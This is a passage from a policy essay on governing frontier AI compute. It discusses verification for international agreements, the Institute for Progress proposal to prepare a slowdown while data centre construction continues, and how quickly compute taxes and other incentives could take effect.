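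An antitrust waiver would also not stop a company from leaving the agreement to win the others' customers. A law binding every company would remove both problems within one country.

### Agreements between states

Governments can't appeal to a higher court when a rival cheats, so they have to watch each other. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this need for monitoring helps explain why arms control is rare. Inspections thorough enough to reveal cheating may also show a rival where a country is weak. If less intrusive inspections would miss cheating, the two sides may prefer an arms race to any agreement they could verify.

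The conflict between verification and security is severe for AI. An inspector who confirms that a data centre isn't training a banned model may learn where the chips are, which algorithms they run and how to steal the weights. The Institute for Progress notes that some verification equipment gives spies and hackers more ways in, so engineers have to trade off a cluster's verifiability against its security.

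The alternatives in *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* show the same conflict. In one, inspectors work inside the data centres and publish censored reports, while researchers come and go. The plan's guess is that 47% of algorithmic progress would leak. In the most secretive version, researchers and inspectors live on site and can't leave or communicate with anyone outside. The guess for leakage falls to about 14%, but each government must then trust inspectors it can hardly question. Loss of security would also be a further drawback of monitoring in Gan's model, so an agreement might end sooner than his dates suggest.

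Better equipment could ease the conflict. Besides measuring power, inspectors might one day use cryptographic proofs, which could show what a chip computed without revealing the model. These proofs still slow the computation too much for frontier work. The Institute for Progress wants the US government and industry to build prototypes together and test them against people trying to cheat. It also wants intelligence agencies to look for undeclared data centres, since inspectors can't meter sites they don't know about.

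Diplomacy has so far produced talks but no limits on compute or capabilities. Axios reported in September 2026 that, after President Trump met Xi Jinping that month, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

The Institute for Progress suggests that the two countries use the talks to develop common guidelines for automated AI research and discuss which verification methods each would accept. That would be useful preparation, but either country could take part while building as fast as before.

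### Preparing to slow down while building more

The Institute for Progress wants data centre construction to continue. It wants Congress to speed up grid connections and permits for power lines. It also proposes special industrial zones where communities that accept data centres receive guaranteed benefits, such as tax revenue or school funding. Developers there would have to supply enough new electricity and pay for grid upgrades. The think tank calls a ban on new data centres draconian because a ban would slow AI research and deny people the compute to solve other problems.

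The think tank's case rests partly on uncertainty about whether AI progress is speeding up. When the think tank published its recommendations, Anthropic's own tests suggested an acceleration, but Epoch AI's independent benchmarks up to August showed no recent speedup. Automated research might also only keep the existing trend going. The think tank therefore looks for measures that cost little if the danger proves small. For example, it proposes giving the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year and having it write guidelines for a sudden acceleration.

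Pacing would start only if AI research crossed a threshold that experts had set beforehand. Companies would then move compute and staff from the riskiest automated research to serving customers, developing new applications or doing safety work. Fist and Khan, who co-wrote the proposal, think capabilities might still improve faster than they do today with good preparation.

The plan also relies on a longer American lead to allow time for a slowdown. The Institute for Progress thinks that, in the best case, tighter chip controls, protection against distillation and better security could extend the lead from about eight months to more than two years.

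This is a serious argument against capping chips now, especially in only one country. Existing models do useful work, and a cap imposed too early would give up those benefits and perhaps the lead. But the plan depends on acting at the right moment, and METR's later estimate for Anthropic suggests that some acceleration has already begun. If progress accelerated sharply, officials would have to notice that it had crossed the threshold, agree on what it meant and redirect the companies' chips within weeks. Every data centre built in the meantime would add to the compute available if officials failed.

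### How quickly incentives could work

A tax could become law faster than most AI regulation. Faivre and Cen point out that Congress can pass tax bills with a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while other bills often need a larger majority. The government also already has staff to collect and audit taxes. But companies respond slowly when they have already paid for their chips. If running a unit costs only $2 million, a developer that already owns 100 units would keep using 70 of them under the $20 million tax, whereas a developer buying new chips would stop at 50.

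Other incentives take longer or depend on limits that don't yet exist. Liability usually takes effect only after someone has been harmed and a court has ruled. Plan A's transparency requires monitored data centres and an agreement between two rivals. Agreements between companies could start within days if the government permitted them, since only a few developers are at the frontier. However, any developer could leave just as quickly.

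None of these measures seems fast enough alone if AI begins to double the speed of research every few months. In that case, the AI Futures Project's customers-only pause is more direct and probably quicker to start. If progress stays gradual, a tax that rises with demand might be enough to slow development, as long as other countries adopted it too.

Incentives could still help a limit last. Suppose the government in the example kept its cap of 50 units and added the $20 million tax. If demand then doubled, abolishing the cap would be worth about $563 million a year to the developer, compared with $1,563 million without the tax. The developer would have much less reason to lobby against the cap, though it would also have a reason to lobby against the tax. The reward for a secret unit would stay at $50 million, because the developer would also avoid the tax on chips that inspectors can't find.
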